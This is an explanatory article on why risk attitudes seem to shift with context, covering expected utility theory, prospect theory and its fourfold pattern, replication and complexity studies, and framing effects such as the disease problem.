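# Risk preferences that change with context

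## What a risk attitude is and what counts as inconsistency

A risk attitude, or risk preference, is how a person or organisation chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble. Mathematicians and economists have written about risk attitudes since the eighteenth century, and they have long puzzled over why the same person or organisation often seems to have more than one. For example, a woman might insure her house and also buy a lottery ticket. If the house is worth £200,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the policy pays out £200 on average. The premium is £300, so she pays £100 extra to avoid the risk. The lottery ticket costs £2 and gives her a 1 in 10 million chance of winning £10 million, which is worth £1 on average, so she is also paying £1 extra to take a risk. Whether this makes her inconsistent depends on what she wants from her money.

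### Expected value, utility and the certainty equivalent

The averages in this example are expected values. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli reported that mathematicians generally agreed on this rule, and he tried to explain why people do not follow it. His test case was the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the usual modern version, the prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite. Yet, as Schilirò (2017) points out in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, people always put a limit, often a low one, on what they would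 pay to play.

Bernoulli's answer was that people weigh the utility of money, meaning how desirable an outcome is to them, and that an extra pound adds less utility the more pounds a person already has. The expected utility of a gamble is the same kind of average as before, with utilities in place of sums of money:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each x is a possible outcome, p is its probability and u(x) its utility.

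Suppose that every doubling of money adds one unit of utility. This is a logarithmic function, the kind Bernoulli proposed. Someone who owns £10,000 is offered a coin toss that would either lose them £5,000 or win them £10,000. They would end up with £5,000 or £20,000, an expected value of £12,500. If £5,000 has a utility of 0, then £10,000 has a utility of 1 and £20,000 has a utility of 2. The toss therefore has an expected utility of 1, the same as keeping the £10,000. This makes £10,000 the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is £2,500 less than the expected value.

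A chooser is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher. On a graph of utility against money, risk aversion appears as a concave curve, which flattens as it rises, risk neutrality as a straight line, and risk seeking as a convex curve, which steepens as it rises.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, showed how to work out a person's utilities from their choices. Stefánsson gives an example in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit must choose between a banana for certain and a lottery that yields either an apple or a citrus fruit. The chance of the apple is raised until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 75%, the banana's utility is three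 quarters of the way from the citrus fruit's utility to the apple's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Another is independence, which says that if two gambles share the same chance of the same outcome, that shared part should not affect how a person ranks them.

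Some philosophers object that the curve runs two things together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it just as much as the first but hates to put a guaranteed cup at risk. Expected utility theory assigns both the same concave curve, although only the first drinker gets less from the second cup. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, separates the two motives by adding a risk function r, which sets how much weight a chooser gives to the better outcomes. For a gamble with two results, the value becomes

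u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better result. If the second drinker values cups equally and has r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth ¼ × 2, or half a cup. The definition at the head of this section covers both drinkers, because it concerns the trade a person will make and leaves the motive open.

### Beliefs, unknown odds and acceptable risk

Someone may refuse fire insurance because they are willing to take risks or because they think a fire is unlikely. Two neighbours may have the same utility curve and identical houses, but one puts the yearly chance of fire at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The first then has an expected loss of £200 and the second £20, so the second may well turn down a £300 policy because of their beliefs about fire. Expected utility theory separates beliefs from values, using a probability function for beliefs and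 a utility function for values, but an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which one produced it.

Someone can be neutral about gambles with known odds and still dislike unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The classic demonstration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather have $100 if a red ball comes out than $100 if a black one does. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices, because the first suggests fewer than 30 and the second more than 30. The curvature of utility can't explain these choices either, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

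An acceptable risk level is the largest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period or number of uses, that a decision-maker will permit. A water company might permit one contamination incident in a thousand years of running a plant. That number depends partly on the company's risk attitude, but also on the benefits of running the plant, the cost of making it safer, and whose water is at risk. Analysts often add up risks and benefits across people, which *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis* treats as a departure from economists' own ideal of rationality. No individual's risk attitude can settle whether one group should bear a risk for another's gain.

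The operators of an AI system are the people and organisations that build, deploy or direct it and are answerable for its risks, such as the developer that trains a model, the hospital that uses it, or the saver who tells it to manage a portfolio. An operator has to decide both what gambles the system should take on someone's behalf and how much chance of serious harm to permit.

### One curve for insurance and lottery tickets

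In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same person would buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Earlier economists had mostly given up on utility as an explanation of risky choice. If each extra pound always adds less utility than the last, nobody should accept even a fair bet, yet many people accept unfair ones. Friedman and Savage kept expected utility but changed the shape of the utility curve, making it concave at low levels of wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at the top. A person near the upper end of the lower concave section buys insurance because a fire would move her down the steep part of the curve. She also buys a lottery ticket because a prize could move her up through the convex section, where each extra pound adds more utility than the last.

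*Wobbly Utility*, a short essay, illustrates why an extra dollar might be worth more than the one before it. A workman has $30,000 and needs another $5,000 for the down payment on a home in a better neighbourhood. Each dollar toward that sum brings him closer to a different life, so he gambles for it while insuring what he has. Friedman and Savage included the concave stretch at the top of the utility curve because they had noticed that lotteries usually offer several prizes. If the curve kept getting steeper, ticket buyers would want all the money in one jackpot.

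Friedman and Savage hypothesized that people behave as if they consulted "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance, not that anyone actually does so, and they wanted readers to judge the hypothesis by its predictions. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes the passage at length. Its predictions are poor. Someone whose wealth lies in the middle of the convex stretch should welcome a fair coin toss for thousands of pounds and refuse fairly priced insurance against moderate losses. The very rich, on the final concave stretch, should never gamble. Harry Markowitz, later famous for his theory of investment portfolios, raised objections of this sort in 1952. The economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler, whom Schilirò cites, credit him with exposing "a host of patently false predictions".

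Friedman and Savage had given each level of wealth a fixed utility. Markowitz corrected this by giving utility to departures from customary wealth, the level a person is used to, which can differ from present wealth just after a windfall or a loss. Customary wealth is thus the reference point from which a person counts gains and losses. The bends in the utility curve shift with customary wealth, so both rich and poor people can enjoy small gambles.

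Markowitz based the shape of his utility curve on an informal survey, which Scholten and Read describe in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*. His respondents preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a certain 10 cents, but a certain $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. With losses they did the opposite, preferring a certain loss of 10 cents to a one-in-ten chance of losing $1, but a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million to a certain loss of $1 million. Markowitz also assumed that utility has an upper and a lower bound, as a University of Oxford talk abstract notes, so the curve must eventually flatten out in both directions.

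The choice about the $10 million loss is awkward because it is the reverse of buying insurance. The homeowner fits Markowitz's curve only if losing the house falls within, or not far beyond, the range where each further pound lost hurts more than the one before. Later tests have supported his account of gains more than his account of losses. In 1980, Hershey and Schoemaker offered choices between sure amounts from $1 to $10,000 and 1% chances of a hundred times as much, and found the pattern he described for both gains and losses. Hogarth and Einhorn ran three studies in 1990 with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Choices about gains again moved from risk seeking toward risk aversion as the sums grew, but choices about losses moved in either direction or hardly at all. In Scholten and Read's own experiments, most people followed Markowitz's pattern for gains, but their choices about losses fell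 into five different patterns.

The idea of a reference point has outlasted the details of his curve, and prospect theory, the best-known later account of risky choice, builds on it. But using a reference point creates a problem that Friedman and Savage did not have. If the value of £10,000 depends on what the chooser compares it with, anything that changes the comparison can change the choice, even a change of wording.

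### Stakes, goods and presentation

When a risk attitude seems to change between two decisions, the first thing to check is whether the stakes changed. In the earlier coin toss, which loses £5,000 or wins £10,000, a person with £10,000 and a logarithmic utility function was indifferent to the bet. If the same person had £100,000, the toss would leave them with £95,000 or £110,000. Its certainty equivalent would be about £102,225, so the bet would clearly be worth taking, even though the utility function is the same. Friedman and Savage defended their insured gambler in this way, by placing the fire and the jackpot on different parts of one utility curve.

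A person's attitude to risk may also change because the kind of good has changed. Someone who cannot tolerate a second cup of coffee is risk-averse about coffee, but this doesn't imply anything about their attitude to risk with money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary writers define an outcome to include every fact about the chooser's situation that matters to the chooser. A utility function over such outcomes can flatten quickly for coffee, slowly for money and differently again for health. A person who takes risks with savings but avoids risky surgery may simply care about money and health differently.

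The remaining possibility is that only the presentation changed, not the stakes or the goods. Imagine a savings account that will hold £12,000 at the end of the year, and a rival account that will hold either £5,000 or £20,000 with equal chance. One brochure describes the results as gains from £5,000, so the saver chooses between a sure gain of £7,000 and an even chance of gaining £15,000 or nothing. Another describes them as losses from £20,000, so the saver chooses between a sure loss of £8,000 and an even chance of losing £15,000 or nothing. Suppose a saver picks the safe account after reading the first brochure and the risky one after reading the second. No utility curve over final wealth, whatever its shape, can produce that pair of choices, because in both cases the saver compares the utility of £12,000 with the average of the utilities of £5,000 and £20,000.

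Invariance requires that preferences not change when the same options are described differently. Expected utility theory assumes it, but *anomalies in expected utility theory* lists it among the assumptions that people's responses to wording contradict. By the same reasoning, preferences should not depend on how someone asks for them. If a person chooses gamble A over gamble B, then A should have the higher certainty equivalent, so naming a higher price for B contradicts the choice. Preferences also should not depend on how the options are grouped, since two bets that will both pay out tonight offer the same possible totals whether the form lists them on one page or two.

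This is why a switch between safe and risky options plainly violates invariance only when nothing but the presentation has changed. When the stakes or the goods differ, the person is valuing different outcomes, and a single set of preferences can rank one gamble above its safe alternative and another below. The person might still violate another axiom, such as independence, but the switch alone does not prove it. When only the presentation differs, the person strictly prefers the safe option under one description and the risky option under another, even though the options are the same. This does not settle whether the person is irrational.

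The word "plainly" applies only if we agree that the outcomes are the same. Stefánsson reports a view on which winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed £2,400 is a worse outcome than winning nothing when there was no safe option, because the first comes with disappointment. On that view, many apparent inconsistencies are differences in outcome. This is reasonable when someone really feels the disappointment, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes without limit, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice. For the savings accounts, a fairly simple check is to show the saver both brochures and ask whether they offer the same thing.

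## Gains, losses and small probabilities

The saver's choice of the safe account from one brochure and the risky account from the other is puzzling only if people value final wealth. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses instead, as they do in Markowitz's account. They drew a different curve from Markowitz's and also proposed, as he had not, that people may give a 5% chance more or less than 5% of the weight in a decision.

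Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from hypothetical choices given to students and university staff. In one, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family at the time, to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble has the higher expected value (3,200). When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect. Very small probabilities produced the opposite preferences. 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 pounds to a sure 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

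When a curve flattens in both directions, each further pound won or lost matters less than the one before. Such a curve can explain the first pair of answers if it bends enough, but it predicts the opposite of the second pair. It makes winning 5,000 worth less than a thousand times as much as winning 5, so people would refuse the long shot. Kahneman and Tversky needed something else to explain why people accept it.

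### How the theory values a gamble

Prospect theory divides a decision into two phases. The chooser first settles on a reference point and sorts the outcomes into gains and losses, then values each option. The theory has formulas only for the second phase, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) acknowledge in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that nobody has a formal theory of the first. This gap matters because the reference point can shift after a run of wins or losses, or with the wording of a problem, as in their well-known example about a disease outbreak.

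The value function v gives the worth of a gain or loss of size x. In the 1992 version it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slightly as it moves away from the reference point, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by about 1.84 instead of 2. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

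The weighting function w turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and a 95% chance gets 0.79. The weights exceed the probabilities up to a point between a third and two fifths, and fall short of them above it. The curve is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, so raising a chance from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, increases its weight more than raising it from 30% to 40%. Someone may know that a chance is 5% and still act as if it deserved more weight, so decision weights don't measure beliefs.

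A gamble with one prize is worth w(p) × v(x). For a 5% chance of winning $100, the weight is 0.132. Raising 0.132 to the power 1/0.88 undoes the curvature of the value function and gives 0.0998, so the certainty equivalent is about $10, twice the expected value. The same steps give certainty equivalents for a 95% chance and for losses. The table compares all four with the median answers of the people whose choices Tversky and Kahneman used to estimate the formulas.

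| Gamble | Expected value | Decision weight | Certainty equivalent from the formulas | Median answer | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | 0.13 | $10 | $14 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | 0.79 | $77 | $78 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | 0.11 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | 0.85 | −$83 | −$84 | Risk-seeking |

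This is the fourfold pattern. People gamble on a small chance of a gain but settle for less than the expected value when a gain is nearly certain. With losses, they pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small risk, but they gamble when a loss is nearly certain. The person in the third row would pay $8 to avoid a risk that costs $5 on average, as a buyer of insurance does. The person in the fourth row rejects a sure loss of $90 and takes a gamble that costs $95 on average.

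Most of the pattern comes from the weights. If people curved their values as above but weighted outcomes by their true probabilities, a 95% chance of $100 would be worth about $94, just under its expected value of $95. A 5% chance would be worth about $3, which implies risk aversion, but people seek risk in that row. Loss aversion does not affect the pattern, because the 2.25 multiplies both the sure loss and the risky one and cancels out.

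The woman who insures her house and buys a lottery ticket overweights the chances of both a fire and a jackpot, so explaining her choices no longer requires a utility curve with bends in it. But the formulas are no guide to what she would pay. With the 1992 parameters, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £200,000 has a certainty equivalent of about −£877, which implies she would pay far more than her £300 premium. A 1 in 10 million chance of winning £10 million has a certainty equivalent of about £140, but the ticket costs £2 and nobody would pay £140 for it. Tversky and Kahneman considered their weighting formula a reasonable approximation only between 5% and 95%, and they warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them completely.

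### Gambles that mix gains and losses

Loss aversion matters when the same gamble can end in either a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large the possible gain would have to be for them to accept a coin toss with a given possible loss. The median answer was $61 for a loss of $25 and $202 for a loss of $100, so the gain had to be at least about twice the loss. With the median parameters, the formulas give about $274 for the $100 loss, well above the median answer of $202. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for each person and took the median of each parameter separately, so the medians together may not describe any one person.

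Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether the boundary between gains and losses matters. One coin toss offered a $50 loss or a $150 gain. Another offered a $125 loss or a gain that participants chose to make the two tosses equally attractive. The median choice was $301, so an extra $75 of possible loss required $151 of extra gain. They then added $150 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that every outcome was a gain. In this version, a $75 cut in the smaller prize required only $101 more in the larger one. A utility curve over final wealth would have to bend implausibly sharply within $150 to explain this difference.

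The main technical change between 1979 and 1992 concerns gambles with many outcomes. The earlier theory transformed each probability separately. Suppose a ticket pays one of ten sums between $90 and $99, each with a 10% chance. The 1992 formula gives a single 10% chance of a gain a weight of 0.186, so weighting each sum separately would produce a total weight of 1.86, and the ticket would seem better than a sure $100, even though it can never pay that much. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, prevents this by ranking the gains and applying the weighting function, w, to the chance of getting each sum or a better one. The best sum gets a weight of w(0.1), the next best gets w(0.2) − w(0.1), and so on, so the weights for this ticket add up to 1. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. For a gamble with a single prize, the two versions use the same rule.

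### How well the pattern holds up

The 1992 estimates came from only 25 graduate students, who received a flat $25 for three sessions. For each gamble, the students used a computer to choose between the gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then repeated this with seven more amounts in a narrower range. At probabilities of 50% or more, all 25 were mostly risk-averse for gains and mostly risk-seeking for losses, and 22 of them showed the whole fourfold pattern. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why so many of the students showed the same pattern.

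In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, updating only the currency and amounts. With all countries combined, 15 of the 16 preferences that were statistically significant in 1979 reappeared in the same direction. The exception was the preference for a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The new participants split almost evenly between those two options.

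Ruggeri and colleagues also compared answers across pairs of questions, such as the choice involving 3,000 and 4,000, presented as gains and then as losses. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, but 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than the 1979 originals.

The reflection effect had the lowest success rate, 73% across countries and contrasts, and its failures clustered at the lower probabilities. The reversals for 80% and 90% chances appeared in every country. The contrast between choosing a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 or a sure gain of 5, and the same choice with losses, succeeded in 63% of countries. The contrast that used chances of 20% and 25% succeeded in only 16%, because people had no clear preference about either the gains or the losses. So in simple choices, the evidence for the fourfold pattern is stronger for likely outcomes than for unlikely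 ones.

Ruggeri and colleagues calculate that prospect theory can account for 91% of the paired answers, against about 44% for expected utility theory. This comparison exaggerates prospect theory's advantage, because each contrast allows four combinations of answers and three of them are consistent with the theory, so random answers would fit it 75% of the time. A fairer comparison is between people who switched in the direction prospect theory predicts (47%) and people who switched in the opposite direction (9%). If the switches were careless mistakes, the two figures should be about equal.

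Most of this evidence involves imaginary money. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which Kachelmeier and Shehata let students earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. However, they showed little of the risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities that is also part of the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the procedure, in which students stated the price at which they would sell each bet. People tend to name selling prices higher than the certainty equivalents that their choices imply.

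### Pricing a gamble and choosing one

If selling prices can remove one part of the pattern, the method used to measure risk attitudes might be responsible for other parts too. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, tested this with real payoffs. When participants put prices on gambles, the fourfold pattern appeared. When they chose between a gamble and its expected value in cash, their decisions were indistinguishable from random choice. The difference held when the same people did both tasks, even after they had a chance to review and change their answers.

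This does not overturn the 1979 results, which also came from choices. Questions about likely gains and losses produced large majorities then, and again in all 19 countries of the replication. But the choice between a sure 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000, which compares a gamble with its expected value, produced one of the less reliable reversals there. The table of four certainty equivalents is therefore best read as a description of how people price gambles, and is a weaker guide to which ones they will choose.

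The fourfold pattern needs qualifying even as a description of prices. In the 1992 formulas, multiplying a prize by ten multiplies its certainty equivalent by ten, so the size of the stake can't turn risk seeking into risk aversion. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) describes an experiment on what people would pay for lotteries. The results confirmed the fourfold pattern, but the size of the stake changed both the strength and direction of people's risk attitudes even when the probability stayed the same.

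### The same pattern without risk

Pricing a gamble is harder than choosing between a gamble and a sum of money, so the difficulty itself may produce the pattern. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this possibility in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). The experiment presented each lottery as 100 boxes, one of which the computer would open at random. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Participants also valued what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100, in this case $22.50, for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake, whatever the person's risk attitude.

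The 184 participants in the main experiment, whom Oprea recruited online, overvalued mirrors with few $25 boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse when the boxes held losses. By Oprea's measure, this fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. When half of a mirror's boxes held a loss of, say, $10 and the other half held a gain, people demanded a gain well above $10, even though anything above $10 guaranteed a profit. People who strayed further from expected value in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. If the fourfold pattern came purely from a taste for or against risk, participants should have shown it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

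Oprea concludes that the pattern consists largely of mistakes people make when something is hard to value. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so arithmetic does not seem to be the difficulty. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and use a rough method instead. They might, for example, start near the middle and adjust too little. Suppose someone moves every valuation a fifth of the way toward the middle, which is $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses. They would value the $2.50 mirror at $4.50, the $22.50 mirror at $20.50, the −$2.50 mirror at −$4.50 and the −$22.50 mirror at −$20.50. These are the four deviations of the fourfold pattern, and they arise here without any attitude to risk.

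Random answers can also produce this pattern. Someone who clicks at random on a list running from $0 to $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too much for the poor mirror and too little for the rich one. In a comment on Oprea's paper, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants violated the rule that more money is better at 5 to 10 times the rate found in earlier studies. According to the revised version of the comment, their noisy answers artificially produced the fourfold pattern, the loss aversion and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries. Participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

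Another comment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms*, used a simpler check on the mirror tasks and found that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25. This suggests that many people did not understand what they were pricing, and no account of complexity as a mild pull toward the middle predicts it. Participants who passed the check gave mirror valuations much closer to the true averages.

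Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, argues that the critics' result depends on looking at the median participant. Among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the median valuation of a mirror may be correct while many individual valuations are wrong, and those errors lean strongly toward the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Random errors around the right answer need not lean that way, but they can when the list of possible answers is bounded, so the lean alone does not show that people were using a shared rough method.

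Data Colada, a blog on research methods, presented the paper as a rejection of prospect theory's explanation of risk taking. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, answers that the paper does not challenge prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and asks whether that behaviour reflects people's tastes or errors in working out what something is worth.

The comprehension failures cast serious doubt on the 97% figure. When three quarters of a sample misread the task, similar answers to lotteries and mirrors may only mean that people did not notice the difference. Oprea's own follow-up supports this concern. Its 113 university students had more training and five times the incentives, and the fourfold pattern in mirrors fell to 82% of its strength in lotteries, while the equivalent figure for loss aversion was 54%. However, the pattern also shrank in the lotteries themselves, which is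 hard to explain if it is purely a taste. More money and better instruction could well reduce mistakes, but they should not change what people want from a gamble.

Banki and his colleagues take correct answers about mirrors as a sign that the same person's answers about lotteries reflect real preferences. Oprea had raised a difficulty with this inference in the original paper. Once people know the average of the boxes, they know exactly what a mirror is worth, but they still have to work out how much they mind the risk in the lottery. Even participants who understand everything could therefore get every mirror right and still use a rough method for the lottery.

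## The same outcomes described in different words

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes in different words changes people's choices. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) introduced what became the standard example, a question about an epidemic in which only the wording changed. Kahneman and Tversky's questions about 3,000 and 4,000 pounds don't test invariance, because winning money and losing it are different outcomes.

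### The disease problem

Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes and treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read about the consequences in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths.

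| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means the other 400 die, so the two sure options have the same result. The two gambles are also equivalent, and each saves 200 people on average. As with the two savings brochures, no utility curve over the final outcome can explain a switch. Nobody answered both versions, so the data don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the people in them (72% plus 78%, minus 100%) would have chosen the sure option under the first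 wording and the gamble under the second.

Experiments with money can come close to this test. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, describes experiments in which people receive $6 and then choose between losses. A sure loss of $4 leaves them with $2, the same as a sure gain of $2 without the gift. But people in the loss version have received the $6 and may feel that it is theirs, so the two versions differ in more than wording, unlike those of the disease problem.

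Wording can also make a chance look like a certainty. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, but only 42% chose the $30 gamble. One participant in ten played for real money. Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 is certain only for players who get past the first stage.

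They also cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. Neither example changes the wording from gains to losses, so a framing effect does not require that change.

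### Kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which describes a sure option and a gamble either as gains or as losses. Attribute framing describes a single feature positively or negatively, as when beef is labelled 80% lean or 20% fat. The label affects how much people like the beef, but it can't reveal their attitude to risk because they aren't choosing between a sure option and a gamble. Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. For example, a leaflet might describe what people gain from cancer screening or what they risk by skipping it.

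The evidence for these effects varies in strength. Psychologists usually measure them with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* pooled 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found 0.44 for both risky-choice and goal framing, and 0.26 for attribute framing. Kühberger reports that other meta-analyses did not reproduce the goal-framing result, finding either an effect of about 0.10 or no reliable effect.

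The disease problem is poor evidence that a government can change behaviour by rewording its health advice. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020. The framing effect was unrelated to how closely people said they followed safety measures. But the survey didn't reword the safety advice, so this is only indirect evidence about public messages.

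Positive and negative wording also affects moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50. They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones.

### How large the effect is

In 1998 Kühberger combined more than 100 studies of framing and risk, with about 30,000 participants, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed these data using p-curve, which corrects for publication bias by estimating the effect from statistically significant results alone. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but this one raised it to 0.52. Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias. The estimate may instead have risen because the method left out versions of the task in which wording hardly matters,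 since those rarely give significant results.

Studies that publish every result avoid this problem. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues had teams around the world repeat 13 psychology experiments with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. In the disease problem, they replaced the United States with the participants' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease. The framing effect was about 0.60. Across the 13 experiments, results differed little between laboratory and online samples, or between samples from inside and outside the United States.

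In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. That gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the 50-point gap in the original study. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, a 2022 paper by DeKay and colleagues, reports an average gap of about 26 points across many tiny experiments, each with its own combination of subject matter, stakes, probabilities and layout. A new study should therefore find an effect roughly half the size of the original, almost certainly in the same direction.

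A shift of this size doesn't always reverse the majority's choice. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that in an American sample from 2024, 24% chose the gamble when the standard wording described gains and 48% did when it described losses. A majority therefore preferred the sure option in both versions (76% and 52%). The results still violate invariance, because the wording changed how many people gambled. But prospect theory predicts that a typical person will be risk-seeking in the loss version, and most of these people were not.

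The disease problem is now so famous that some participants have seen it before, but this doesn't seem to matter. About a quarter of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, said they knew it. In *Online panels in social science research* (2019), 74% of Mechanical Turk workers chose the sure option when the problem described lives saved, and 41% did when it described deaths. Prior exposure made no difference to the size of the effect.

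### What makes it larger or smaller

Steiger and Kühberger's estimates of the framing effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the details of the task. Probability is one detail that matters. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (DeKay and Garge, 2023) describes an inverted-U pattern, in which wording has less effect at probabilities such as 1% and 99% than at moderate ones.

The fourfold pattern could explain this. Suppose one programme saves 6 of the 600 people for certain and the other has a 1% chance of saving everyone. Described as lives saved, the second programme offers a small chance of a large gain, and people tend to take such gambles. Described as deaths, the choice is between 594 certain deaths and a 99% chance of 600, and people also tend to gamble when a loss is nearly certain. If the first programme instead saves 594 people for certain and the second has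 a 99% chance of saving everyone, the same pattern predicts that people will tend to choose the first under both wordings. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the wording matters most at intermediate probabilities.

The framing effect also depends on the size of the stakes. In a 2002 experiment that Kühberger cites, he and his colleagues used both real and hypothetical money. They found the usual effect for larger sums, but with small sums people took the gamble however the options were described. Some studies have found that time pressure enlarges the effect and that making people deliberate shrinks it.

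Stress may have a similar influence. Rachev and colleagues found a larger framing effect among people who reported more stress and more worry about the coronavirus, and judged the overall effect to be larger than in normal times. Im and Chen's separate analysis of the same pandemic survey, with over 100,000 people, found an effect of 0.61 on a scale close to Cohen's d. This is very close to Klein and colleagues' result, so the pandemic probably didn't enlarge the effect by much.

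Differences between people explain little of the framing effect. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between the effect and whether people think reflectively or intuitively, and only a small one with skill with numbers. Experience has no consistent influence either.

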